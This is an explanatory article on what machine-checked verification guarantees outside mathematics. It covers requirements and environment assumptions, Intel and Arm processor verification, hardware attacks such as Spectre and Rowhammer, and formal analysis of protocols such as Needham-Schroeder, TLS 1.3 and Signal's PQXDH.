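# How far formal verification reaches beyond mathematics and software

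## What a machine-checked guarantee says

Formal verification uses machine-checked proof, or exhaustive search by a computer, to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The system may be a program, a circuit, a communication protocol or a set of railway signals, as long as someone can describe it exactly enough to reason about it mathematically. Tony Hoare published rules for deducing a program's behaviour from its text in 1969, and in the early 1980s two groups, one in the United States and one in France, independently worked out how a computer could automatically check every state of a small system. For a long time, people used formal verification mainly for mathematics and small, critical programs. Engineers now also use it on processors, cryptographic libraries, smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) and cloud services, and researchers have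 tried it on vehicles, the empirical sciences, strategy games, and legal and everyday argument.

Testing, the older alternative, checks only the inputs someone tries, and a failure may lie in one that no one tried. A proof can cover every input at once, much as a proof in school algebra covers every number x. It shows that if the system matches its description and runs under conditions the environment model allows, it will meet its specification. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must do or never do. An environment model formally describes the conditions the designers assume the system will run in, such as which inputs can arrive, how late a message may be or how far a sensor may err.

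People write both of these, and either can be wrong while the proof is right. Suppose the specification for a program that sorts a list of names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that throws the names away and returns an empty list meets it, and a computer will accept the proof. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same names as the input. Engineers have long distinguished verification, which is checking that they built the system right, from validation, which is checking that they built the right system. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, repeats this distinction in its glossary.

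### The tools, and what they need from a person

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (until recently called Coq), that checks every step of a formal proof. The user writes the definition of the system, the statement to prove and usually the outline of the argument. The assistant fills in routine steps and displays what remains. It then either accepts the proof or reports an error at a particular line. A fairly small piece of code called the kernel rechecks each inference, so a bug in the much larger code that finds proofs should not let a false proof through. The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be right for the proof to mean what the user intended. The trusted base also includes the specification, and often the compiler and the hardware. Proof assistants are the most widely applicable of all these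 tools, since they can handle more or less anything that mathematicians can state and prove, including statements about infinitely many cases. They also require a lot of labour, which can run to years for a large system.

Model checking automatically searches the reachable states of a described system for one that breaks the specification, so the user doesn't have to write a proof. The user supplies the possible states, the permitted moves between them and a property to check. The property is often an invariant, a condition that holds in every reachable state, such as that the two traffic lights at a crossing are never both green. Two lights with three colours each have nine combinations. The tool starts from the initial one, follows every permitted change, and stops when it finds a bad state or runs out of new ones. If it finds a bad state, it returns a counterexample, a concrete run of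 the system that breaks the specification. Engineers often value this more than a clean verdict because it shows them what to fix. The number of states grows quickly with the size of the system, and thirty on-off switches already have more than a billion joint settings. Modern tools can treat huge sets of states together, but users commonly shrink the system as well, checking three servers where the product will have thousands. The result then applies only to three servers, and only to their design. Establishing conformance, the agreement between a verified design and the code or device meant to implement it, takes separate work.

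An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays or strings of bits and looks for values that make it true. To prove a claim, a user asks the solver for values that would make it false. If none exist, the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the claim holds in every case. Suppose the claim is that the sum of two 8-bit numbers, each from 0 to 255, is never smaller than either of them. That is true in ordinary arithmetic, but an 8-bit circuit keeps only the remainder after division by 256, so the solver can return 200 and 100, whose sum comes out as 44. Sometimes the solver returns "unknown" or runs until the user gives up, because some of these problems are very hard and others have no general method of solution. Few people write the formulas by hand. A programmer annotates the code with what must hold before and after each routine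 and with an invariant for each loop, and another tool translates the annotated code into formulas. A solver is a much bigger program than a kernel, so its users must trust more code unless it also produces a proof that a small independent checker can confirm.

With any tool, people write both the description and the property, and the computer checks whether the description satisfies the property. Facts about the rest of the world affect the result only if people included them in one or the other.

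### How the world enters the proof

The standard account of how it comes in is from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out, before a system is built, what it should do. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out this account in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997), starting from the observation that a customer's wishes concern the environment, and the machine only as a means. On her page about the work, Zave goes further and says that only the environment matters for requirements.

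A machine interacts directly with its environment at only a few points. A lift controller can switch a motor and read sensors in the shaft, but it can't directly control the position of the car, which is what passengers care about. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, connects the two using facts about the equipment. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore leaves the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Without those facts, nothing about the car's position would follow from the controller's behaviour.

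In symbols the scheme is

W, S ⊢ R

where W is the set of assumptions about the world, S is the specification of the machine, R is the requirement, and the sign ⊢ means that one can prove what stands on its right from what stands on its left. (Zave and Jackson wrote K, for domain knowledge, in place of W, and Jackson wrote E, for environment.) S may mention only what the machine can sense or control. Jackson is particular that the relation is one of entailment and not the implication "if W and S, then R". The implication could itself be one more factual claim about the environment, whereas entailment means that R follows with no further knowledge of the environment at all. Every fact that the argument uses has to stand on the left, in writing, where somebody can dispute it.

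A thermostat is small enough to work through in full. R is that the room stays between 18 and 22 degrees. S is that the heater starts when the sensor reads below 19 and stops when the sensor reads above 21. W includes the assumption that the sensor's reading differs from the true temperature by at most 0.5 degrees. This is not enough for a proof, because a radiator takes time to warm up and keeps giving off heat after it stops. W must therefore also include the assumption that after each switch, the room's temperature drifts at most another 0.5 degrees in the same direction before reversing. Finally, W must include that the room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off and that, apart from this drift, it warms while the heater runs and cools while the heater is off.

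Given these assumptions, the proof is short. While the heater is off, the reading is at least 19, so the room is at 18.5 or more. When the reading drops below 19, the heater starts and the room loses at most another half degree, so it never falls below 18. While the heater is on, the reading is at most 21, so the room is at 21.5 or less. When the reading rises above 21, the heater stops and the room gains at most another half degree, so it never exceeds 22. The same argument applies to every later cycle. The bounds leave no margin, since 19 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 18 and 21 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 22.

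Suppose the sensor starts reading 3 degrees too high. The heater now starts only when the room falls below 16 degrees, and the room can cool to 15.5 before the radiator takes effect. The heater stops when the room passes 18. The room therefore swings between about 15.5 and 18.5 degrees and is below the limit most of the time, so R is false. S is still true, because the heater started every time the reading fell below 19 and stopped every time it rose above 21. An inspector checking a log of readings and switchings would find no fault. The proof is also still valid, and a computer rechecking it would accept it again, because it only derives R from W and S together. R can be false because W no longer holds.

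A different part of W fails on a hot July day, because the room then warms even with the heater off, and no better rule for the heater would help. Jackson gives a similar example of a lift customer who wants a passenger's request cancelled if that passenger gets out early. This wish is easy to formalise, but no controller could fulfil it, because ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another.

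Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson count the work on requirements as complete. One calls for a proof that the requirement follows, and another for a proof that the specification and the domain knowledge, W, are consistent with each other. But W needs only to have been "checked informally" as true of the environment, and the requirements as acceptable to the customer. The consistency proof is needed because, as Jureta explains, anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a contradictory specification would satisfy every requirement. If W included both the claim that the sensor's error is at most half a degree and the claim that it reads 3 degrees high every morning, a proof assistant would accept a proof of R, but also a proof that the room freezes.

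The words in R must also refer to something specific in the world. R mentions the temperature of "the room", but the air by the window may be two degrees colder than the air beside the thermostat. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary that draws on the 1997 paper, uses "designation" for the informal description that ties a basic formal term to something in the environment. A designation is written in plain prose, and no proof assistant can check it.

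*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023), another set of course material from Waterloo, shows how hard it is to eliminate the assumptions in W. In its example, a traffic light never shows green in two crossing directions at once, and the requirement is that crossing cars do not collide. The requirement follows only if drivers also obey the signals and the cars work. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler try to make these assumptions unnecessary with steel walls that rise on red and with radio control of the cars, but each device still depends on working hardware and power. They advise going through the assumptions one at a time and asking how likely each is to fail, what the consequences would be, and whether the machine should watch for the failure. For the thermostat, this might mean adding a second sensor and an alarm that sounds when the two disagree. That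 would have caught the slip of 3 degrees, but it relies on a new, weaker assumption that the two sensors do not drift together.

When a proof fails, Godfrey and colleagues check whether the requirement is unreasonable, the machine does too little, or there are too few assumptions about the environment. Adding an assumption is tempting because it is easy to write. A designer who cannot make the thermostat proof work with a sensor error of half a degree can assume a perfect sensor instead, and the computer will accept that assumption as readily as a realistic one.

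### Three gaps, and an adder that closes them

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) name the ways a guarantee of this kind can fail. They discuss code written by AI agents but make clear that the problems are decades older. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what the specification says. The model gap is the difference between the environment model and the world in which the system runs. They write M for the environment model and W for the real world, so their M corresponds to W in the formula above. The evaluation gap occurs when a check accepts a system that breaks its own specification in a case the environment model allows, most often because nobody tested that case.

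In the thermostat example, the sensor that reads 3 degrees high is a model gap. There would be a requirement gap if the people in the room also wanted to sleep, but the heater clanked on and off all night while keeping the temperature within the permitted range. There would be an evaluation gap if the builder tested the controller on twenty winter days and missed a programming error that appears only on 29 February. Fixing one gap does not fix the others, so a better sensor would not stop the clanking.

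A sound proof closes the evaluation gap. For a fixed specification and a fixed environment model it covers every admitted case, provided that the proof system is sound and the trusted base correct, and Krentsel and colleagues point to real systems for which engineers have done this, among them the operating-system kernel seL4. They hold that in an open and changing world nobody can generally certify the other two gaps as closed. Part of what people want is tacit, and they recognise an unacceptable result more easily than they can state the rule against it. As for the world, one might try to write down a complete formal description of it, but that description would be another environment model, and its faithfulness would again lie outside the proof. Meanwhile workloads, hardware and adversaries change. (The philosophers Brian Cantwell Smith and James Fetzer pressed related points in the 1980s.)

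This claim is only about certification. A gap that nobody can certify as closed may still be very small, and Krentsel and colleagues accept that formalization helps to narrow both gaps, because it makes people state their assumptions and because counterexamples expose omissions. The thermostat example supports this, since nobody had mentioned the radiator's lag until the proof required it. They worry about people skipping the comparison with the world, because a sound proof from a misstated specification persuasively certifies the wrong thing.

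Their example of complete closure is an adder, a circuit that takes two 8-bit numbers x and y and returns a third. It has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible input pairs. Suppose people want only that the circuit output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair, under fixed rules of Boolean logic. The requirement gap closes because the formula states everything they want. The model gap closes because the environment model contains every input pair and the rules that govern the gates, and nothing else affects the property. A proof closes the evaluation gap. At this size, so does checking every pair, which takes an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

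The requirement gap is closed only under that supposition. If the customer expected ordinary addition, 200 + 100 = 44 would be a defect, and the gap would reopen even though the circuit and proof were unchanged. Krentsel and colleagues limit the closure to this single property. Timing, power consumption, heat tolerance and behaviour under faults would each require an addition to the specification and to the environment model, and each addition could have gaps of its own. For example, an adder that delivers the right sum too late for the rest of the chip fails in use, even though its proof is still valid.

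Other domains resemble the adder to varying degrees. Pure mathematics is very similar, because a proof checked inside a fixed formal system depends only on that system's rules. The model gap almost disappears, although a mathematician can still translate a conjecture into the wrong formal statement. A digital chip is a little less similar, since it has a published instruction set as its specification but also depends on a good deal of physics. The thermostat is less similar still, though its requirement fits in one line and anyone can remove and calibrate its sensor. For each domain beyond mathematics, then, the questions are who sets the specification and how well anyone can bound the part of the world on which the result depends.

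## Industrial use in computer chips

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The Pentium calculated quotients digit by digit using a table on the chip, and five entries that should have held 2 held 0. Few divisions used those entries. One that did was 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which is about 1.33382 but came out as about 1.33374. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that the error affected their work. After a public outcry, it agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked and took a charge of $475 million.

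Division is an unusually good subject for proof, because an international standard fixes the correct result for every pair of inputs. A whole processor comes fairly close. Its maker publishes an instruction set, which lists what each instruction does to memory and to the registers (the processor's small working stores), so most of the specification exists before anyone proposes verification. A chip also has a fixed number of storage cells, each holding 0 or 1, so it has finitely many possible states, though far too many to list. Nobody can rewire a circuit after manufacture, so the Pentium's owners needed a new chip, although later processors accept updates that work around some defects.

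Testing works poorly for arithmetic because there are too many possible inputs. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009), point out that an instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Before manufacture, engineers can run the design only in simulation. A simulation of the full Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the finished chip. A year of simulation on one machine therefore covers about 0.03 seconds of the chip's running time, and all the simulation on Intel's server farm before manufacture covered a few minutes.

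### Three ways to check a circuit

Engineers describe a chip at several levels of detail. The central description, at the register-transfer level, is a kind of program that states what each register will hold after the next tick of the clock. More detailed descriptions specify the gates, and then the layout of transistors and wires. Equivalence checking proves that two of these descriptions behave identically. The tool pairs up their registers, assumes that each pair currently holds the same value, and searches for a case in which the logic would give some pair different values at the next tick. For example, one description might compute "(a and b) or (a and c)" while the other computes "a and (b or c)", which needs fewer gates. The two expressions give the same result for all values of a, b and c. If the tool finds no differences for any pair, and the two circuits start in the same state,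 their registers will always match.

Equivalence checking is the most widespread formal method in the industry. According to *Formal Hardware Verification*, a set of Intel slides (Seger, 2015), by 2015 entire designs went through equivalence checking before manufacture, and ordinary design engineers ran the tools. The method needs no separate specification because each description of the design serves as the specification for the next. For the same reason, it can't detect a mistake that both descriptions contain. If the register-transfer description has a wrong division table, a circuit that matches it will have the same wrong table.

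Intel's engineers mostly use symbolic simulation to check the arithmetic itself. An ordinary simulator given a = 1 and b = 0 at the inputs of a one-bit adder computes a sum of 1 and a carry of 0. A symbolic simulator takes the letters a and b instead, and computes that the sum is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and the carry is 1 when both are. One run covers all four cases, or all 2¹²⁸ cases when there are two 64-bit inputs. The engineer then compares the resulting expressions with the ones the specification requires.

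The expressions can grow until they fill the computer's memory. One remedy is to replace a signal that shouldn't matter with X, meaning "unknown". An "and" gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 even if its other input is X, so the calculation can often continue. If the final result is still correct, it is correct whether the signal was 0 or 1. A result of X is inconclusive, and the engineer must put some detail back. Kaivola and colleagues verified most operations directly, but had to split floating-point addition (on numbers stored as a fraction and an exponent) into cases and break multiplication and division into successive stages.

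Property checking, the third method, applies model checking to a statement about the circuit, such as "every request receives a reply within ten cycles". It suits the control logic that decides which instruction goes where and when. Arm has used it on whole processor pipelines.

### Replacing tests at Intel

Intel first verified the floating-point circuits of an entire design on the Pentium Pro, as a one-off research project. Over the next decade its engineers verified more circuits, at first while still running a full programme of tests. On the Core 2 they began to cut back tests in the areas that proofs covered. Partway through the Core i7 project, Intel decided to make formal verification the main check before manufacture on the execution cluster, the part of the processor core that carries out calculations. This cluster implements more than 2,700 micro-instructions, the small steps into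 which the processor breaks its published instructions. Engineers still used simulation extensively to exercise the early design and did a moderate amount of stress testing, but they dropped coverage-driven testing, in which a team lists every interesting situation it can think of and runs random inputs until it has hit most of them.

For each micro-instruction the team proved a statement that, slightly simplified, reads

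D ∧ E ∧ N ⇒ result = spec(inputs)

where D contains the basic conditions for running the instruction, E the assumptions about signals from the rest of the chip, and N the assumptions about the cluster's own internal state. The team then had to prove N. It did so with an invariant of roughly 800 parts, showing that the invariant holds when the circuit starts up and that each clock cycle preserves it. The number is so large partly because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in idle regions, so that many facts which would be obvious with every clock running needed a proof.

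E plays the same role as the assumptions about the world in the thermostat example, except that here the "world" is the rest of the chip, which Intel could inspect. The team automatically translated the assumptions into small monitoring programs and ran them during simulations of the full processor. A violation meant that either an assumption was wrong or a neighbouring part was working incorrectly. These checks led to many corrections.

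The project took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people working at any one time, which Kaivola and colleagues call comparable to a testing team for such a cluster, "perhaps slightly on the high side". Much of the labour lay in writing specifications. The published manuals helped, but internal operations often lacked precise documentation, and where the manual left a result undefined, compatibility with older chips sometimes demanded a particular one. The design also kept changing under the team, so it reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week. (Seger shows another design of 3.5 million lines in which 250,000 changed in a single week.)

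Kaivola and colleagues list five bugs they missed. Three reached the first silicon, and Intel fixed them before the chip was ready for production. Full-chip simulation caught the other two before manufacture. No proof had accepted a circuit that broke its specification. In two cases the team hadn't yet verified the logic, and in the other three the specification was wrong. One specification treated a condition as irrelevant when it mattered. Another specification and its circuit both reused material from an earlier project and missed an intended change. In the last case, the cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory system, but the protocol produced the wrong kind of error signal for the programmer.

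The same engineers explain why few companies had gone this far. If a team adds a modest formal verification effort to thorough testing, the tests find most of the bugs first and get the credit, and the formal work finds nothing new. Proving part of a block doesn't save much testing either. Coverage-driven testers rely on exercising the situations they listed to find, by chance, those they forgot, so they still have to exercise the proved part. Proof saves work only when it replaces most of the testing, which is a large risk for a team without experience. Intel had years of reusable proofs to build on. Seger reports that by 2015, complete verification of more than 3,000 micro-operations in this cluster had become routine.

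### Whole pipelines at Arm

A modern processor works on many instructions at once, in a pipeline, and passes results from one instruction directly to the next before storing them. Programmers should never notice. Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, describe a system for checking that they don't. The model checker starts with an empty pipeline and lets any sequence of instructions enter. When the instruction under test finishes, extra verification code reads off the registers as they were just before and just after. For an addition that takes its inputs from registers n and m and puts its output in register d, the check is

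after[d] = before[n] + before[m]

The formula is trivial, but it must hold whatever the preceding instructions left in the pipeline. In one processor that had already reached Arm's final stage of development, an instruction could read its input from the wrong place if it followed a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest sequence that triggered the fault had five instructions, which had to fall into particular halves of a double pipeline. A model checker found the fault in two minutes when checking about a dozen properties of this kind.

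Arm built a tool that translates the instruction manual into a form the model checker accepts, because writing thousands of such formulas by hand would have been slow and error-prone. The larger of the two instruction sets has 1,280 instruction encodings, and its manual is more than 2,500 pages long. Arm first tested the translated manual with the programs it uses to test processors, running billions of instructions. For each new design, engineers then had to write only the code that finds the registers, typically about 2,500 lines.

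Arm tried the method on three processors, then used it in the development of five more, and found bugs in all eight. Floating-point and vector instructions accounted for 25% of the bugs, memory instructions and branches for 21% each, and integer instructions for 18%. Reid and colleagues had excluded the floating-point and memory units themselves, which Arm checked by other means, so the bugs in those areas were in the surrounding control logic.

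The results are weaker than a proof of the whole processor. The model checker checks sequences only up to some length, so it would miss a fault that needs a longer one. A guarantee for every length would require invariants like Intel's. Reid and colleagues also say that complete verification would have to cover exceptions, instruction fetching and the memory management unit. They chose a method that finds bugs early and needs few specialists, and junior engineers did most of the work in the trials.

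Anyone may implement the open RISC-V instruction set, which has let outsiders try the same thing. Darbari, whose company sells verification services, reports in *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* that he found faults in zeroriscy, a core that its designers had already tested and manufactured. His work on Ibex, a successor then still in development, shows that an assumption can hide bugs. When he assumed that no debugging requests would arrive, the tools proved every instruction check. Once he allowed them, about 57 checks failed, almost all because of one bug. A request that arrived while the processor was decoding an instruction could corrupt that instruction.

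Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, verified a version of Ibex with added hardware memory protection. They proved that its stream of memory reads and writes always matches the one prescribed by the official machine-readable specification, which goes well beyond checking separate instructions. They also proved that the processor never gets stuck.

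### What "proved" means for a physical chip

The dispute over what it means to call a chip "proved" began before any of these projects. In the 1980s a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a small processor for safety-critical equipment, and promoted it as mathematically proved. Avra Cohn, who had carried out much of the formal proof at Cambridge, objected to that claim in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). Her proofs linked a top-level specification to more detailed descriptions of the design, but they stopped well above the level of logic gates, which the laboratory's engineers had checked by other methods. She also argued more generally that a proof relates two mathematical descriptions, so it cannot cover the designer's intention or the physical chip.

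Charter Technologies, a firm that had acquired rights to market VIPER, sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging among other things that the claims of proof had misled it. The firm went out of business before the case was heard. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who recounts this history in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), records a reply from defenders of the claims that if only a fully formal derivation counts as proof, then most of mathematics is unproved. That is a fair defence of informal proof, but it doesn't answer Cohn's point about silicon. Seger's slides of 2015 still show the same limits, with a solid formal link through the middle of the design process and question marks at both ends, where ideas become a specification and where a layout becomes a chip.

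Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits differences in timing, which instruction sets don't specify. A fast processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work before it knows. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, and the registers end up as the manual requires. But the discarded work may have read a secret and then fetched data from a memory address that depends on the secret. That data stays in the processor's cache, a small, fast copy of recently used memory, and an attacker can detect it because later access is quicker. A processor with this weakness can pass Arm's addition check and every check like it, since they compare the contents of registers and ignore timing.

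Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of cells could drain charge from the rows beside it and flip their bits, an effect known as Rowhammer. They produced errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Logical descriptions of memory do not allow a read to change a neighbouring row, so they miss this physical effect.

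Verification researchers can extend the specification to cover timing leaks like Spectre, because the register-transfer description already includes time measured in clock cycles. Mohammad Fadiheh and colleagues (2019) ran a model checker on two copies of a processor that differ only in a secret that the running program may not read. The tool reports a leak if the secret can ever make the copies behave differently in a way the program could detect, even if only in timing. They found a leak in a simple design that lacks the kind of speculation Spectre exploits and that many people had assumed was safe. Later researchers have checked processors against a "leakage contract", a written statement of what an instruction's timing may reveal.

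The reply is less convincing for Rowhammer. An engineer could assume that no bits flip as long as nobody reads a row more than a certain number of times between refreshes, and then prove that the memory controller enforces the limit. But engineers have to find that limit by measurement, and they have to keep measuring because it differs between modules and has fallen as manufacturers pack cells more tightly.

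### Evidence from industrial use

Surveys give a rough idea of how common these methods are. In the 2022 edition of a long-running study by Siemens, which sells verification tools, and the Wilson Research Group, 35% of chip designs used formal property checking and 32% used automatic formal checks, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. The depth of use is harder to judge. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*, which draws on a conversation with Darbari, attributes about half of reported use to ready-made checks that need little expertise. (Language models can now write chip assertions too, though Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, warn that an assertion can pass the tools without capturing what the designer meant.)

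Over the same period, the surveys' best-known measure of success has fallen sharply. In 2022, 24% of projects had a first version of the chip good enough for production. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts the share at 14.4% for 2024 and 5% for 2026. These figures don't show that formal verification fails. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains that the organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so the earlier numbers are not strictly comparable. The 2026 sample of 320 people working on such chips leans towards processors and AI accelerators, and Siemens says the study does not establish a cause. Many of the reported faults involve firmware, power or timing. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* observes that every formal property can pass and the product can still fail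 once its parts interact under real conditions.

The reports from Intel and Arm are better evidence because they name particular bugs. If a model checker finds a fault in a design after months of testing, we don't need a control group to know that the tests had missed it. More testing might have found it eventually, though. Reid and colleagues say that engineers typically find faults like their five-instruction one through long random testing late in development, so some of the benefit came from finding them sooner and more cheaply.

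Companies' continued use of formal verification is also some evidence of its value. Intel went from a single research project to routine use over about two decades. Arm made formal verification the primary check for its floating-point designs, according to *What Arm Achieved by Graduating to a Formal Sign-Off Methodology* (van Blommestein, 2017), written at a firm that supplied the methodology. Managers who fund such work year after year presumably believe it is worth the money. But teams whose projects failed are less likely to publish, and some of those who do publish have services to sell.

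Nobody knows how the same chips would have turned out without formal verification, because no company has given one processor design to two equal teams, one to test it and one to prove it correct. The execution cluster of Intel's Core i7 had fewer bugs in its first silicon than any other cluster on the chip, but it also had unusually good written specifications and years of earlier proofs to build on. In Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?*, an advocate of formal methods concedes that someone still needs to measure what adopting them has done to find and prevent bugs, and wonders whether companies would be willing to disclose the results.

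## Deployed cryptographic protocols and libraries

In cryptography, people can verify both protocols and the code underneath them. A protocol sets out who sends what to whom, for example when a browser and a bank's website agree on a secret key. The code does the arithmetic of encrypting, signing and generating keys, and like a chip's division circuit, it has a published standard to meet. Protocols are harder to specify because the model of their environment has to describe what an attacker can do.

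### An attack that took 17 years to find

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder proposed a protocol for two people on a network to confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key but only Bob can decrypt it. It also uses nonces, which are random numbers a participant generates for a single run. Apart from the steps that fetch the public keys, the protocol consists of three messages between Alice (A) and Bob (B). Here {…}B means "encrypted so that only B can read it", and Na and Nb are Alice's and Bob's nonces.

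1. A → B  {Na, A}B
2. B → A  {Na, Nb}A
3. A → B  {Nb}B

Only Bob can read message 1, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that Bob is there. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice when Nb comes back.

Suppose that Mallory (M) is an ordinary user of the network with his own key, and that Alice starts a session with him.

1. A → M  {Na, A}M
2. M → B, posing as A  {Na, A}B
3. B → A, intercepted by M  {Na, Nb}A
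4. M → A  {Na, Nb}A
5. A → M  {Nb}M
6. M → B, posing as A  {Nb}B

Mallory can't read the message he intercepts in step 3, but it has exactly the form of the reply Alice expects from him. He forwards it to Alice, who decrypts it and sends Nb back to him. Bob finishes the run convinced that he is talking to Alice, though she never contacted him. If Bob is a bank that accepts knowledge of the two nonces as proof of identity, Mallory can now order payments from Alice's account.

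Gavin Lowe reported this attack in 1995. His 1996 paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, showed how a model checker finds it. Lowe described an intruder who can overhear, intercept and replay any message, decrypt anything encrypted with his own key, and build new messages from the nonces he knows. The specification required that Alice complete a run with Bob only if Bob took part, and that Bob complete one with Alice only if Alice took part. The model checker, FDR, confirmed the first requirement and returned the attack as a counterexample to the second. The protocol is safe if everyone who holds a valid key is honest, but in this attack a key holder is dishonest. An incorrect proof of the protocol had already appeared in print.

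The repair adds Bob's name to his reply, which becomes {Na, Nb, B}A. When Mallory passes this on, Alice expects Mallory's name, finds Bob's and stops. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol with one Alice and one Bob, each in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on this small one, so the result covers larger systems too.

### Two descriptions of the attacker

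Lowe's intruder follows the symbolic model of an attacker, often named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. He can encrypt a message with any key he has and decrypt a message if he has the matching key. Without that key, he learns nothing from the encrypted message. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends this assumption of perfect encryption, arguing that no protocol could be secure without it and that the attacks of interest bypass the encryption. ProVerif and Tamarin, the best-known symbolic tools, can handle an unlimited number of simultaneous runs of a protocol, but their search doesn't always finish.

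The symbolic description omits any attacker move that isn't on the list. Some ciphers combine the message, bit by bit, with a secret sequence, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the original. In the usual computer code for text, the digits 1 and 9 differ in one bit. An attacker who can't read a payment order could therefore still change £100 to £900, unless the protocol also protects messages against alteration. The assumption of perfect encryption excludes this attack by definition, so the analysis covers it only if users think to add a rule for it.

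In the computational description, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program that runs in a feasible amount of time and may make random choices. The proof bounds the probability that such a program succeeds, and it does so by reducing the protocol to simpler games that cryptographers believe to be hard. One of them, which Beneficial AI Foundation's *Cryptographic assumptions* writes out in full, is the gap Diffie–Hellman game. A challenger picks secret random numbers a and b and hands over aG and bG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. The attacker has to compute abG, and may ask a helper whether a proposed answer to a problem of this kind is right. In outline, the resulting theorem looks like this:

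Pr[break the protocol] ≤ Pr[win the gap game] + Pr[forge a signature] + Pr[break the message cipher] + ε

where ε covers accidents such as two random numbers coinciding. (A full theorem also multiplies the terms by factors such as the number of sessions.) CryptoVerif partly automates these reductions, while EasyCrypt is a proof assistant in which the user writes the steps.

Nobody has proved that the games on the right are hard, so the theorem depends on assuming that they are. These proofs also take more work, and researchers usually cover fewer combinations of stolen keys than they would in ProVerif. The two descriptions can be combined. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) built an idealised library that works like the symbolic rules but has a provably secure implementation, and used it to show that Lowe's repaired protocol withstands active attacks when it runs with real ciphers. Neither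 description normally includes the program that carries out the protocol, or how long that program takes to run.

### What analysis changed in deployed protocols

Almost every secure website uses TLS. Researchers tended to find attacks on its earlier versions after release, and the designers then patched them. Researchers analysed version 1.3 while it was still in draft, before the Internet Engineering Task Force finished it in 2018. Cas Cremers and colleagues (2016) used Tamarin to examine a proposal that let a client prove its identity some time after connecting. They found an attack much like Lowe's, in which a client that connected to a malicious server ended up authenticating that server's separate connection to an honest one. The designers then tied the client's signature more closely to a particular session. In 2017 Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Bruno Blanchet and Nadim Kobeissi published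 symbolic and computational proofs for a later draft.

In 2019, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found a gap in the security proofs for TLS 1.3. The protocol lets two machines connect using a key they already share, and the proofs had assumed that, with a given key, one machine always acts as the client and the other as the server. If each machine uses the key in both roles, an attacker can reflect a machine's messages back to it, and the machine will connect to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error.

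Signal, the messaging service, offers a better documented example. In 2023 it published PQXDH, a protocol for agreeing on a first key with someone who may be offline. Its purpose is to protect today's messages from an adversary who stores them until a quantum computer can break the older mathematics. PQXDH keeps the old protocol's four Diffie–Hellman values, DH1 to DH4 (the last is optional), and adds a secret SS:

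SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ DH4 ‖ SS)

The sign ‖ joins strings end to end, and the function KDF derives the session key SK from the result. SS comes from a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, which uses the recipient's public key to produce a fresh secret and an encrypted copy that only the recipient can decrypt. Signal's KEM was Kyber, which the American standards body NIST later standardised, with small changes, as ML-KEM.

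A team from Inria, the company Cryspen and Signal analysed the protocol with ProVerif and CryptoVerif. *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) reports two notable weaknesses. One arises because the sender receives the public keys through Signal's server, which the analysis treats as untrusted, and the specification didn't require different kinds of key to be distinguishable. A malicious server could send an elliptic-curve key where the sender expected a KEM key, and the sender might then compute a guessable SS. Sending a KEM key in place of an elliptic-curve key would weaken three of the four Diffie–Hellman values, so adding even a secure KEM could have made the protocol weaker than the one it replaced.

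The other weakness arises when an attacker has stolen one of Bob's KEM keys. The attacker learns SS from a message to that key, then constructs a ciphertext that yields the same SS under another of Bob's keys that wasn't stolen. Bob accepts it, so the theft can still do damage after he deletes the stolen key. The standard definition of a secure KEM doesn't exclude this.

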